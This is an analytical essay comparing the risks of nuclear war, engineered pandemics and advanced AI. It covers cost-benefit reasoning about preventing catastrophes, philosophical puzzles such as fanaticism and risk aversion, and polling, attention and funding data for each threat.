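| 0.1% | 20v | 16v | 8.3v | 2.8v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.01% | 200v | 160v | 82v | 26.9v | 3v | 0.1v |

Thorstad compares someone who has a 20% chance of dying on each day of a weekend with someone who faces the same daily risk for a whole year. The first should do a great deal to survive Saturday. The second is almost certain to die before the year ends, and might do better to enjoy the time left.

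Thorstad finds the usual reasons for expecting safety unconvincing. Ord hopes that humanity will grow wiser, for example by becoming more united. Thorstad replies that some countries already contain at least 5% of the world's people, so a united humanity would have at most 20 times as much at stake as they do, which is far too little to explain a drop in risk from 20% to 0.01%. In Leopold Aschenbrenner's economic model, richer societies spend more on safety because extra consumption means less to them. Thorstad objects that the model treats consumption as the source of danger, whereas the danger from AI and biotechnology comes from technical progress. Settling other planets would protect people from an asteroid, but a virus could travel with the settlers.

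These replies work well against anyone who is confident that the danger will soon pass, but they do less to show that it won't. Thorstad also sets aside the possibility that advanced AI could end the dangerous period by giving a single system the power to manage other risks. That is a significant omission when so many forecasters rank AI as the greatest risk, though giving a single system that much power could itself be the permanent loss of control they fear.

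A reviewer in The New York Review of Books uses nearly the same model to make the opposite complaint. If Ord's estimate of a one-in-six risk applied to every century, humanity could expect about six more centuries. Permanently halving the risk would add another six, and leaving only natural risks would raise the total to 10,000 centuries. The reviewer objects that each success makes the future longer and so justifies a greater sacrifice, until people owe everything to descendants who may never exist. Thorstad's result shows that this escalation depends on lasting reductions in risk. Work that makes only the present century safer has limited value unless something else makes later centuries safe.

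The possibility that the danger is temporary matters even if we aren't sure of it. Suppose there is a 10% chance that risk falls to 0.01% after this century, and a 90% chance that it stays at 20% forever. The expected gain from a 10% cut is 0.1 × 200v + 0.9 × 0.1v, or about 20v. If the chance of safety is only 1%, the gain is still about 2v, nearly all of it from the unlikely case in which humanity has a very long future.

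## Deciding how much a small probability should count

In Thorstad's last example, nearly all the gain comes from a case with only a 1% chance of being true. Expected loss also often comes mostly from unlikely cases, because a large enough harm can outweigh a small probability. A catastrophe with a 1% chance of killing all 340 million Americans within a decade has an expected toll of 3.4 million deaths, more than eight times the number on American roads in a decade, even though it will probably kill nobody.

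If a road-safety programme and a measure against a catastrophe are each expected to save 1,000 lives, both give people a slightly smaller chance of dying. Some people distrust the comparison because an expected toll is an average over many possible outcomes, and a country will live through only one of them. The road-safety programme will save roughly 1,000 lives. The measure against a catastrophe will most likely save no one, and if it does save lives, nobody may ever know. But a smoke alarm can be worth buying even though its owner will probably never need it.

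### A sum that counts only people now alive

Suppose a measure cuts the chance that everyone in the United States dies in the next decade from 1% to 0.9%. The reduction is 0.1 percentage points, so the expected number of lives saved is

0.001 × 340 million = 340,000

To compare lives with costs, US agencies use the value of a statistical life, which comes from what people will pay for small reductions in their own risk. If each of 10,000 people would pay $1,420 to remove a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $14.2 million to prevent one death on average. That is the current figure in the US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), which the department updates for prices and incomes. The measure is therefore worth

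340,000 × $14.2 million = $4.8 trillion

Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, report that the United States spent about $3 billion on biosecurity in 2019, much of it poorly suited to the worst pandemics. They put spending on catastrophic risk from AI at less than $100 million a year, based on a 2020 estimate that is surely out of date. These figures don't by themselves show that governments spend too little. That depends on whether governments could reduce the risk further for less than the reduction is worth.

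Shulman and Thornley think the United States can reduce the risk of catastrophe with measures such as prototype vaccines, better protective equipment, monitoring of wastewater for new pathogens, steps to prevent accidental nuclear war, and research on AI safety. They expect the whole package to cost the country less than $400 billion over ten years and to cut the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least five billion people by at least 0.1 percentage points.

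They then choose unfavourable assumptions. They value a statistical life at $7 million, the bottom of the official range for 2021, and assume that the country pays at once but gets the benefit only after ten years, discounted at 7% a year. The benefit still comes to $646 billion, about $517 billion of it to Americans already alive. With assumptions they consider more reasonable, including a cut of 0.5 points, the benefit is more than 20 times the cost. These figures exclude any benefit to distant generations.

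Shulman and Thornley's figure of 0.1 percentage points is a judgement. They defend it by imagining a huge set of worlds that fit what we know about ours, and claim that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in every thousand. How plausible that is depends on the size of the danger. They start mainly from Ord's estimates, which put the risk at 17% over a century and 1.85% over a decade, so the package would have to remove about a twentieth of the risk. The superforecasters of 2022 gave a 9% chance by 2100 of a disaster that kills a tenth of humanity, and a 1% chance of extinction. The chance of five billion deaths must lie between the two, which means between 0.13% and 1.2% a decade. At the bottom of that range, the package would have to remove more than three-quarters of the danger, which is hard to believe.

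A smaller cut in the risk would still justify the package's cost, though. With the current value of a statistical life and the other unfavourable assumptions unchanged, the package breaks even if it cuts the risk by about 0.03 points. That is still almost a quarter of the risk on the most sceptical reading, but less than a fortieth at the top of the superforecasters' range.

The value of $14.2 million per life may also be too high for a risk reduction this large. At that value, cutting the risk of death by 0.1 percentage points is worth $14,200 to each person, or nearly $57,000 to a family of four, and many families could not pay that. People who would pay a given amount for a tiny reduction in risk may not pay ten times as much for a reduction ten times as large. But the package would cost only about $1,200 per person over the decade, so its benefits would still exceed its cost if the value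 of a statistical life fell by two-thirds.

For pandemics, Shulman and Thornley also make an argument based on COVID-19 rather than on forecasts of unprecedented events, which makes it the most persuasive of their calculations. By one estimate, COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. If a pandemic that bad happens once a century, the yearly risk is 1%, and cutting it by a fifth is worth $32 billion a year. They expect their pandemic measures to cost less than that.

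Cost-benefit analysis is less settled as official practice than it was when they wrote. In January 2026 the US Environmental Protection Agency stopped putting a money value on the health benefits of its air-pollution rules. According to Mondaq's *Debate Erupts Over EPA Cost-Benefits Math* (2026), the agency did so because the figures seemed more certain than they were. That objection applies more strongly to a guess about AI than to estimates based on decades of air-pollution data. But a government that refuses to estimate the benefit still has to decide how much to spend.

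### Where the argument stops

Shulman and Thornley don't think this reasoning justifies every measure that would make extinction less likely. A refuge from which a few thousand people could rebuild civilisation might matter enormously to the long-run future, but it would save hardly anyone now alive, so it fails the test. They would let citizens pay for refuges out of moral concern, as people pay to protect wilderness they will never visit. If Americans were willing to give an average of $5 a year each, the government could spend about $1.65 billion a year.

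They also reject a policy based on the premise that the loss of future generations would be overwhelmingly bad. They think it would justify extreme sacrifices for tiny reductions in risk, such as cutting pensions and medical care to fund sealed underground colonies, and that voters would throw out any government that tried it. They argue that governments would lose little by rejecting such a policy, because the most effective measures already pass the ordinary test. That claim is plausible for AI safety research, which is cheap, but it would fail if the only effective protection against AI turned out to be giving up much of its economic benefit.

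The choice of test also changes which risks take priority. For the next century, Ord estimates a 5% chance of a full-scale nuclear war and a 0.1% chance of an existential catastrophe from such a war. Preventing nuclear war therefore looks relatively more important to someone counting lives now at risk than to someone counting all future generations.

### When the expected loss has no limit

A country has a finite number of people, so the sum above can't grow forever. But expected loss sometimes can grow forever, as the economist Martin Weitzman showed in 2009 in work on climate change. His "dismal theorem" requires a fat-tailed distribution, in which probability falls only slowly as outcomes get worse, and harm that grows without limit as people's consumption approaches zero.

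Suppose that each step towards ruin doubles the harm, and that each step is half as likely as the one before. If the first step has a 1% chance and does one unit of harm, the expected loss is

(1% × 1) + (0.5% × 2) + (0.25% × 4) + … = 1% + 1% + 1% + …

which never stops growing. If each step is only a quarter as likely as the one before, the tail is thinner and the total settles down:

(1% × 1) + (0.25% × 2) + (0.0625% × 4) + … = 1% + 0.5% + 0.25% + … = 2%

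Weitzman thought we should expect fat tails when we have little experience of a risk. With few observations, we don't know how widely outcomes can vary, and allowing for that ignorance raises the probability we assign to extremes. A society that took an unlimited expected loss literally would give up almost everything it had to reduce the danger slightly.

William Nordhaus, another climate economist, replied that the theorem holds only if the tail is fat enough to outweigh the growth in harm and the harm has no ceiling. He found the second condition implausible because it implies that a society would pay nearly everything to avoid even a minute chance of ruin, and no society spends like that to prevent asteroid impacts. Weitzman's own analysis gives a finite answer once he caps the loss, but that answer depends heavily on the size of the cap.

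A catastrophe can kill at most the eight billion people alive, so the expected number of deaths cannot be infinite. Weitzman's concern about the tail still applies. Most of the expected loss may come from the worst cases, for which there is the least evidence, and an analyst who leaves them out because the data are poor may leave out most of the problem.

### Why catastrophes can't be assessed one at a time

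*Averting Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2015) identifies a flaw in assessing each threat separately. A society that has paid for one precaution is poorer when it considers the next, and the combined benefit of several precautions isn't simply the sum of their separate benefits.

In a simple version of Martin and Pindyck's model, a society would give up as much as 50% of its consumption to remove either of two dangers, and removing each costs 45%. Each is therefore worth removing on its own. But the society would give up at most 67% to remove both, and removing both would leave it with 0.55 × 0.55, or 30%, of its consumption, a loss of 70%. It should therefore remove only one. Martin and Pindyck also show that the danger that would be best to remove on its own may be one to leave alone when the society can remove several others instead.

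This is a serious objection to very expensive precautions, such as halting a whole technology. It matters much less for Shulman and Thornley's package, which would cost little more than a thousandth of US national income each year. Paying that much for one measure would hardly affect what the country could afford next.

Even cheap measures against the same threat can have overlapping benefits. Shulman and Thornley imagine a 10% chance that an engineered pathogen infects more than 1,000 people, and a 10% chance that such an outbreak becomes an existential catastrophe, for a total risk of 1%. Safer research halves the first figure and early detection halves the second. Either measure alone removes 0.5 percentage points, but adding the other then removes only 0.25 more. A ministry that assessed them separately and summed the results would overstate their combined benefit by 0.25 points.

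### Tiny chances of enormous stakes

In a story by Bostrom, a mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to return the next day with a fabulous reward. Pascal doesn't believe him, but however small a chance Pascal gives the promise, the mugger can name a reward large enough to make handing over the wallet the better bet. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, had earlier named this problem "Pascal's mugging". Philosophers use the term "fanaticism" for the underlying view that, for any certain good, a tiny chance of a sufficiently greater good is better.

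*Effective altruism, risk, and human extinction* (Pettigrew, 2022) gives an example closer to real choices. A donation to a malaria charity has a 90% chance of saving ten children who would each live another 70 years, an expected gain of 630 years of life. Another donation lowers the chance of extinction by one in a million billion. If humanity would otherwise have at least nine billion billion years of life ahead of it, the expected gain from this donation is at least 9,000 years, more than 14 times as much. A donor who maximizes expected years of life should then choose the second donation and let the children die, even though nobody could ever detect the donation's effect on extinction risk.

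One proposal is to ignore probabilities below some threshold, but the result then depends on the period over which the risk is measured. A 1% danger spread over a decade is about 1 in 365,000 on any given day. A government that assessed the risk daily and ignored anything below 1 in 100,000 would do nothing on any day, even though the danger over the decade was 1%.

Another option is to put a ceiling on how good or bad an outcome can be. Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas illustrate the problem with this by imagining a dying person who has a ticket that guarantees one more year of good life. The person can repeatedly swap their ticket for one that gives ten times as long but is 0.1% less likely to work. Each swap looks like an excellent deal. After 10,000 swaps, the ticket is for an unimaginably long life, but the chance of getting it is about 1 in 22,000. Anyone who would rather have the certain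 year must either say which swap to refuse or accept circular preferences.

Nobody has a satisfactory solution to fanaticism, but the case for spending more to reduce catastrophic risks doesn't need one if it counts only people now alive. At most eight billion lives are then at stake, so a mugger can't make up for a tiny probability by claiming a larger number. A one-in-a-trillion danger to everyone has an expected loss of 0.008 lives, worth about $114,000 at the US figure for the value of a life. Fanaticism is a problem mainly for arguments that rely on a vast future, and for individual donors, whose effect on the risk may be tiny even when the risk itself is large.

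### Risk aversion and the case for extinction

Pettigrew's own argument goes in a disturbing direction. A long future might be wonderful, but it might also be full of misery, so any work that makes a long future more likely also makes a long miserable one more likely. He compares a Happy Future Fund, which tries to secure a long happy future, with a Quiet End Foundation, which seeks a painless end to humanity. The value below is in years of extremely happy life, and the changes are in units of one in ten billion:

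| Future | Value | Chance if nobody acts | Change from Happy Future Fund | Change from Quiet End Foundation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10^19 | 1 in a million | +3 | −2 |
| Long but mediocre, or happy but shorter | 10^13 | Nearly all the rest | +2 | −2 |
| Extinction within a century | 10^6 | 1 in 1,000 | −6 | +6 |
| Long and miserable | −10^19 | 1 in a billion | +1 | −2 |

Someone who maximises expected value should support the Happy Future Fund, because it raises the chance of the best future three times as much as it raises the chance of the worst. But many people are risk-averse. Pettigrew's example is a birdwatcher who would rather be sure of seeing 49 new species than have an even chance of seeing 100 or none. He uses the philosopher Lara Buchak's theory, which allows reasonable people to give extra weight to worse outcomes.

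One version of the theory weights each outcome by the chance of getting at least that outcome, raised to the power of 1.5. An even chance of 100 species is then worth about 35 species for certain (0.5^1.5 × 100). That discount is fairly mild, but the effect on very unlikely outcomes is drastic. A one-in-a-million chance of the best future is treated as one in a billion, while a one-in-a-billion chance of the worst future is treated as about one and a half times its actual size. As a result, a small increase in the chance of misery matters 1,000 times as much as an equal increase in the chance of happiness, so the theory favors the Quiet End Foundation.

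The conclusion depends heavily on giving the long happy future a one-in-a-million chance. If that chance were 50%, with the extra probability taken from the mediocre future, the same risk-averse person should support the Happy Future Fund. The preference switches at about 36%. Pettigrew admits that his probabilities are speculative. He also concedes that the result could reverse, because art, science and other achievements might make a happy future better without making a miserable one correspondingly worse. He finds this move a little ad hoc, though.

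*Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction* (Kowalczyk and Venkatesh, 2024) gives a more practical reply. People who want to avoid a long miserable future can work against its likely causes, such as permanent totalitarianism, war and factory farming. However risk-averse someone is, it is better to shift a given amount of probability from misery to a good future than from misery to extinction. Hastening extinction might not even reduce the chance of misery. Voluntary extinction would need everyone's cooperation, and violent means, such as a war with nuclear and biological weapons, could leave survivors in the misery that the plan was meant to prevent.

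Pettigrew goes further, suggesting that even people who enjoy risk should choose cautiously on behalf of others. He imagines a mountain guide roped to seven companions, some of whom would want to turn back. Most readers will agree that the guide should descend, but Kowalczyk and Venkatesh have a simpler explanation, which is that we have a duty not to expose people to serious harm without their consent. They also point out that our choices affect who will exist and how those people will feel about risk, so there may be no fixed set of attitudes to respect. Mogensen, in *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future* (2022), finds no known way of combining people's attitudes that works when choices change the population.

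### Whether these probabilities are low

The label "low-probability, high-impact", which writers often apply to all three threats, fits nuclear war poorly. Shulman and Thornley put the chance of a full-scale nuclear war this century at around 3%, slightly below Ord's estimate, and they cite an 11% forecast from Metaculus, a forecasting website, for a thermonuclear war before 2070. These probabilities are much closer to those of the risks people insure against than to the chance that the mugger will keep his promise.

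Even the sceptical superforecasters' estimate of a 1% chance of extinction by 2100 is about 1 in 7,800 a year. That is higher than the limit of 1 in 10,000 a year in the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's guideline for serious core damage at a single reactor.

"Low" is a fairer word for some of the separate estimates, such as the superforecasters' 0.01% chance of extinction from an engineered pathogen. For AI, the word could be right or badly wrong, depending on which estimate one believes. The lowest that Hadshar collected, 0.0005% in a century, implies 40,000 expected deaths from extinction, or 400 a year. On that estimate, someone who counts only people now alive should worry far more about road safety. The tournament's AI experts gave 3% by 2100, which implies 240 million expected deaths.

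## Measuring the attention each threat gets

Expected deaths can at least be counted, but attention has no natural unit. Polls, archives and budgets each record a different kind of it.

### How many Americans fear extinction from AI

Three American polls in September and October 2026 asked different questions about AI and the end of humanity, and their headline figures ranged from 33% to 73%. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found that 73% of adults were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. An ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll of 2,545 adults, taken from 9 to 13 October, found that 33% saw a high risk of human extinction due to the growth of AI, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. The London firm Public First polled 2,064 adults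 for Politico from 13 to 15 September, and The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that about two-thirds of them saw at least a moderate risk.

| Poll | Subject of the question | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Politico/Public First | Risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity | Almost certain 17%, significant 20%, moderate 26% |
| Quinnipiac | Concern that future AI systems could threaten human survival | Very concerned 38%, somewhat 35%, not so concerned 14%, not at all 11% |
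| ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos | Risk of human extinction due to the growth of AI | High risk 33% |

Most of the gap depends on which answers each headline figure includes. Quinnipiac's 73% combines people who were "very" and "somewhat" concerned, while the 33% includes only people who chose "high risk". Counting only Quinnipiac's strongest answer gives 38%, and the top two answers in the Politico poll add up to 37%. The difference between the highest and lowest polls then falls from 40 points to five.

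The wording probably matters too. A person who puts the chance of extinction at 2% can be very concerned about it and still deny that the risk is high. "Could potentially threaten human survival" is weaker than "human extinction", since people often survive threats. The ABC poll also asked about more familiar dangers, which may have made extinction seem remote by comparison. In that poll, 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems and 65% a high risk of it eliminating many jobs.

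The strong answers, from a third or more of American adults, are the better guide to how many people take the danger seriously, because it is easy to say "somewhat concerned". But even people who give a strong answer may be expressing alarm more than a considered forecast. If 17% of adults really thought AI was almost certain to destroy humanity, we would expect more of them to change how they live. There is some sign of this in Britain, where almost one in four people told the pollsters Opinium that they had stopped using AI or cut down because of warnings about the threat to humanity. LBC's *Nearly a quarter of Brits cool AI use after 'doomsday' warnings* adds that the vast majority of them had only cut down.

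Not all of this concern is about loss of control. When Quinnipiac made people choose, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% about AI agents acting on their own. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), based on a survey of 2,051 adults in mid-September, found the same order of concern.

Worry about AI has fluctuated. In April 2023, 46% of Americans told YouGov they were at least somewhat concerned that AI would end the human race. By late 2024, according to MarketingProfs, the figure was 36%, although AI systems had improved a great deal. Concern has since recovered among liberals. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 61% of them were concerned in September 2026, up from 42% in 2023, while concern among conservatives had hardly changed.

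YouGov also checked whether the way it asked its 2023 question had made people report more worry. It first asked 20,810 adults, after questions about AI overtaking human intelligence and a proposed pause in AI development, which might have alarmed them. For a second survey of 1,000 adults, YouGov moved or removed those questions, added eight other possible causes of extinction, and first asked whether AI could end humanity at all. The result was again 46%.

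But the second survey also found that only 43% were concerned about the end of the human race in general, while 66% were concerned about nuclear weapons ending it. These answers are inconsistent, because anyone worried about the second should also be worried about the first. Naming a cause seems to make people report concern they otherwise wouldn't, so a poll that names only AI will raise reported concern about AI alone.

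### One question for all three threats

The fairest way to compare the three threats is to ask about them in the same question. YouGov has done this for years, asking people to pick from a list up to three things most likely to cause human extinction. The British figures come from YouGov's *Nearly four in ten people think that nuclear weapons are the most...* (2016) and *There has been a 10pt increase in the number who see artificial...* (2023). Shawcroft's *UK Public Opinion says Nuclear War is Biggest Threat of Extinction*, written on behalf of a disarmament campaign, adds the nuclear figure for January 2025. The American figures come from YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) and *The Rapture* (2025), two surveys of about 1,100 people each.

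| Date | Country | Nuclear war | A pandemic | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Britain | 38% | 27% | 5% |
| January–February 2022 | Britain | 43% | 30% | 7% |
| March 2022 | Britain | 61% | Almost unchanged | Almost unchanged |
| 2023 | Britain | 55% | 29% | 17% |
| January 2025 | Britain | About two-thirds | – | – |
| August 2025 | United States | 55% | 26% | 16% |
| September 2025 | United States | 51% | 26% | 12% |

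Nuclear war ranks first in every survey, and AI ranks far below both nuclear war and pandemics. The apparent fall in the American figure for AI between August and September 2025 is within the margin of error, which is almost four points in each survey.

COVID-19 had little effect on these answers. The share of Britons who picked a pandemic as a likely cause of extinction was 27% in 2016 and 30% after two years of COVID-19. Security Magazine's *Americans See Spread of Disease as Top International Threat* reports that 79% of Americans called outbreaks of disease a major threat to the country in early 2020, up 27 points from the Ebola outbreak of 2014. People seem to have judged that a pandemic could be terrible without ending humanity, which is also what most of the scientific evidence suggests.

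None of these questions mentions engineered organisms. Someone who ticks "a pandemic" may be thinking of a virus from bats, a laboratory leak or a terrorist attack, so we cannot use the series to determine whether the public is aware of the threat that most worries researchers.

The format also exaggerates differences between threats. Someone who ranks AI fourth counts the same as someone who has never thought about it. In the 2023 survey that asked about each cause separately, 66% of Americans were concerned about nuclear weapons ending humanity, 53% about a pandemic and 46% about AI. AI was 20 points behind nuclear weapons in that survey, compared with about 39 points in each 2025 survey. The limit of three choices doesn't fully explain the wider gap, because people in the August 2025 survey picked only about two causes on average, so many who were worried about AI could have added it but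 didn't.

Chapman University asks Americans how afraid they are of a long list of things, most of them unrelated to extinction. Its spring 2026 survey of just over 1,200 people was the first to include AI. Popular Science's *For the first time, artificial intelligence is a top 10 fear* reports that 51.9% feared another world war, 51.9% feared AI harming the political process, and 49.7% feared AI hurting the economy. Biological warfare was a top-ten fear in 2023, when about half of respondents named it. The margin of error is nearly four points, so these fears are roughly equal.

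By this measure AI has caught up with war. But the two leading AI fears are about politics and the economy, and Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* lists others about the environment, work and personal relationships. Someone can have all these fears without ever having considered that AI might kill everyone. GZERO Media's *AI becomes a top global concern* describes a survey of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, in which just over a third ranked AI development among their top concerns for the next five years, ahead of immigration. They too may not have been thinking of extinction, though many of them also described scenarios in which AI "takes control".

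### What comes to mind without a list

In the summer of 2024, Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, asked 1,452 British adults to write down the three things most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years. It didn't give them a list to choose from, because a list reminds people of threats they might not have thought of. A language model sorted the answers into categories and researchers checked the results. Respondents most often named climate change (58%), followed by nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction (42%) and pandemics (37%). Only 9% named AI, compared with 25% who named asteroids and other cosmic events.

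The 9% who named AI without a list is about half of the 17% who had picked it from YouGov's list a year earlier. Climate change, however, rose from 38% with the list to 58% without it, probably because nearly everyone in the Rethink Priorities survey gave three answers. The researchers suggest that people either do not think of AI until somebody mentions it or worry that naming it would sound silly. American concern about AI also fell between 2023 and 2024, which may explain part of the difference.

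This is a better test of salience than a list, but it still prompts people to think about extinction. A harder test is the question Gallup has asked Americans since the 1930s about the most important problem facing the country. People can name anything, so a threat has to compete with prices, crime and the president's latest actions.

That question has the opposite weakness, since it can miss threats that people consider important. Someone who names inflation may still think nuclear war would be vastly worse, but less urgent or less likely this year. A low score therefore shows only that a threat isn't at the front of people's minds.

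### Nuclear fear since the 1950s

Of the three threats, only nuclear weapons have existed long enough to have a long record of public attention. The historian Paul Boyer reported that 64% of Americans named nuclear war as the country's most urgent problem in 1959. By 1964 the figure had fallen to 16%, even though the US nuclear stockpile had more than doubled in those five years. The subject disappeared from the surveys soon afterwards.

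The fall in public attention could have been partly reasonable, even though the stockpile was growing. A larger stockpile meant that a war could do more harm, but the probability of war may have fallen. The Cuban crisis was over, and Washington and Moscow had installed a hotline and agreed to stop testing bombs in the atmosphere. Still, a drop of three-quarters looks too large for these changes to justify.

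The second wave of attention is visible in Google's collection of scanned English-language books. The phrase "nuclear war" is most common there in the mid-1980s, after a decade of tension, protest and rearmament, and its use falls steeply after the Soviet Union broke up in 1991. Books take years to write, so they lag behind the public mood, and a count of phrases includes history and fiction as well as warnings. But the counts do confirm that attention rose to a second peak after the quiet of the late 1960s and 1970s, then declined again.

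Many Americans evidently still feared nuclear war after the Cold War ended, even though it was no longer a leading subject of public debate. In Pew Research Center's *World War III and Nuclear Terrorism* (2010), 58% of Americans thought another world war would definitely or probably happen by 2050, and 53% expected terrorists to attack the United States with a nuclear weapon.

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 revived public fear of nuclear war. In YouGov's polling, the share of Britons who thought nuclear war a likely cause of human extinction rose from 43% to 61% within weeks, while the shares for other causes barely changed. The share for nuclear war fell to 55% by 2023 but rose to about two-thirds by January 2025. In Yenişafak's *Nearly half of Americans fear nuclear war within next decade* (2025), 46% of Americans thought it likely that the United States would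 be in a nuclear war within ten years. Britons have also become more pessimistic about war in general. McDonald (2026) reports in *Majority of Britons believe World War 3 likely to erupt* that 53% thought a global conflict likely within five to ten years, up 12 points in a year.

These expectations are far higher than the specialists' forecasts. In the Forecasting Research Institute's nuclear study, experts gave a 5% chance of nuclear weapons killing more than ten million people by 2045. The questions differ, since a nuclear war could kill fewer people than that, and "likely" isn't a percentage. Still, these polls give little support to the idea that the public underestimates the chance of nuclear war.

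### News, searches, parliaments and research

Counting news stories measures what editors publish, but readers may skip them. In September 2026, many Americans apparently did follow the news that AI companies were calling for a slowdown. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults in which 69% said they had followed it. People tend to exaggerate how closely they follow the news, but even half that share would be a large audience for a story about AI risk.

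Articles about extinction are hard to count with keyword searches. A search for "artificial intelligence" will mostly find stories about share prices, homework and new products, and a search for "nuclear" will find stories about power stations. A search for "human extinction" will miss a report on a missile test that never uses the phrase. Raw counts can therefore support almost any conclusion unless someone reads a sample of the articles.

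Online searches come closer to showing what people want to know. Searches for nuclear war, for example, clearly jumped when Russia invaded Ukraine. But Google Trends, the usual source, reports searches relative to their peak, so it shows when interest rose much better than it shows how many people were interested. A search also takes only a few seconds, and a new film can cause as big a jump as a real crisis.

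Counting keywords in parliamentary records has a similar problem. Stanford University's AI Index found that mentions of AI in the legislative proceedings of 75 countries rose by 21% in 2024 and had grown ninefold since 2016. Most of those debates concerned subjects such as jobs, privacy and schools. In autumn 2026 some leaders did raise the larger danger. King Charles spoke of the "existential dangers" of AI falling into the wrong hands, according to LBC, and the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, promised at the United Nations to make international cooperation on AI central to his country's G20 presidency.

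A law is stronger evidence of attention than a speech because it requires someone to act. The US Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022, for example, requires the government to assess catastrophic risks, though this is a modest demand.

The most quoted comparison in the field comes from Bostrom, who counted papers in an academic database in 2012 and found far more about dung beetles than about human extinction. The comparison is not very informative, because a biologist studying how a virus spreads, or a physicist modelling soot, may add a great deal to our knowledge of extinction risk without using the word "extinction". The count does support Bostrom's narrower complaint that very few scholars studied extinction as a subject in its own right.

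Researchers at Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory estimated that about 2% of AI papers published from 2017 to 2022, or some 30,000, were on safety. They defined safety broadly, including much work on the reliability of ordinary systems. Although the share is small, 30,000 papers is a large literature compared with that on nuclear winter, where the National Academies found too little modelling.

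### Money for reducing the risks

Budgets show what governments and donors were willing to give up, but the totals depend on which spending counts as reducing a risk.

For nuclear weapons, the amount varies by a factor of thousands depending on which spending is counted. The International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons estimated that the nine nuclear-armed states spent just over $100 billion on their arsenals in 2024. The US Department of Energy spends about $2.5 billion a year on nonproliferation, which includes securing material that could be used in a bomb and detecting smugglers. Private donors spend much less on reducing the danger. The MacArthur Foundation, long the largest of them, announced in 2021 that it would leave the field. After its final grants, total private funding fell from roughly $50 million a year to little more than $30 million, or about $1 for every $3,000 that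 governments spend on the weapons.

Supporters of nuclear deterrence would object that the $100 billion also reduces risk, by making an attack suicidal. Some of it does make accidental war less likely, by paying for better warning systems and locks that prevent unauthorised use. But the same budget pays for the warheads, so it can't all count as spending on safety. The private money matters more than its size suggests because it pays for people whom governments are unlikely to fund, including independent critics of their plans and former officials who talk to their counterparts in rival states.

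The Biological Weapons Convention's budget, about $1.4 million in 2020, is the usual evidence that the world neglects engineered pandemics. It is strong evidence about the treaty, which has only a small staff and no inspectors. Lack of money only partly explains these limits. Member states have also never agreed on how to verify compliance, and a larger budget would not settle that.

The treaty's budget is also tiny compared with the roughly $3 billion that the United States alone spent on biosecurity in 2019. Private funding is in the tens of millions of dollars a year. Biosecurity spending also has a version of the weapons problem, since some research meant to protect against dangerous pathogens involves making them more dangerous.

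People in the field estimate that spending on AI safety outside the AI companies was a little over $100 million in 2024. A large share came from Coefficient Giving (then called Open Philanthropy), so AI safety could lose much of this funding if one foundation withdrew, as nuclear policy did when MacArthur left. Governments have begun to fund AI safety as well. In 2023, Britain put an initial £100 million into what became its AI Security Institute.

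GZERO Media puts projected world spending on AI in 2026 at more than $2 trillion. Even if funding for AI safety from outside the companies had grown tenfold since 2024, it would be only about 0.05% of that. This ratio is a poor measure of whether safety gets enough money, just as the cost of seat belts divided by car sales is a poor measure of road safety. The safety figure also leaves out the companies' own spending, which is hard to define because some of the same work, such as training a system to follow instructions reliably, makes it both safer and easier to sell.

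### Where attention lags behind the danger

The table's first two columns of figures give the median forecasts from the 2022 tournament, first for superforecasters and then for experts. The next three give the shares of Americans who were concerned in April 2023 that the threat would end humanity, Americans who picked it from YouGov's list in September 2025, and Britons who named it without a list in 2024. For pandemics, the forecasts cover engineered pathogens, but the polls asked about pandemics of any kind.

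| Threat | Catastrophe by 2100 | Extinction by 2100 | Concerned | Picked from a list | Named without a list | News, searches, parliaments and research | Money to reduce the risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Nuclear war** | 4%, 8% | 0.074%, 0.55% | 66% | 51% | 42% | Peaks around 1960 and in the 1980s; revived in 2022; little modelling of nuclear winter | Private: about $30 million a year; US nonproliferation: about $2.5 billion |
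| **Engineered pandemic** | 0.8%, 3% | 0.01%, 1% | 53% | 26% | 37% | Huge during COVID-19, but mostly about the outbreak | Treaty: $1.4 million in 2020; US biosecurity: about $3 billion in 2019 |
| **Advanced AI** | 2.1%, 12% | 0.38%, 3% | 46% | 12% | 9% | Growing fast in parliaments and research; extinction widely reported in autumn 2026 | Outside the companies: a little over $100 million in 2024 |

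Nuclear war ranks first of the three threats for stated concern in every poll that compares them, and the public expects it sooner than specialists do. Attention rose in 2022, when the danger seemed to increase. But people think about nuclear war less between crises, and private funding has shrunk while the usable stockpile of warheads has grown.

How far that funding lags depends on how much worse one thinks extinction is than a catastrophe with survivors. Both groups of forecasters thought AI was about five times as likely as nuclear war to cause extinction, and AI safety got about three times as much private money, so a donor who cares only about extinction could consider the split roughly proportionate. But superforecasters thought a nuclear catastrophe was about twice as likely as an AI catastrophe. A donor who accepts their estimates and counts lives now at risk has reason to question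 why nuclear war gets a third as much.

In 2025, the public's ranking of AI was almost the reverse of the forecasters'. Americans were more than four times as likely to pick nuclear war as AI from a list of causes of extinction. By that comparison, the complaint that AI was neglected was correct until at least September 2025. The complaint is much weaker for autumn 2026, when a third of Americans saw a high risk of extinction from AI and most had followed news of the companies' calls for a slowdown. The autumn polls didn't ask about the other two threats, so AI may still rank below nuclear war.

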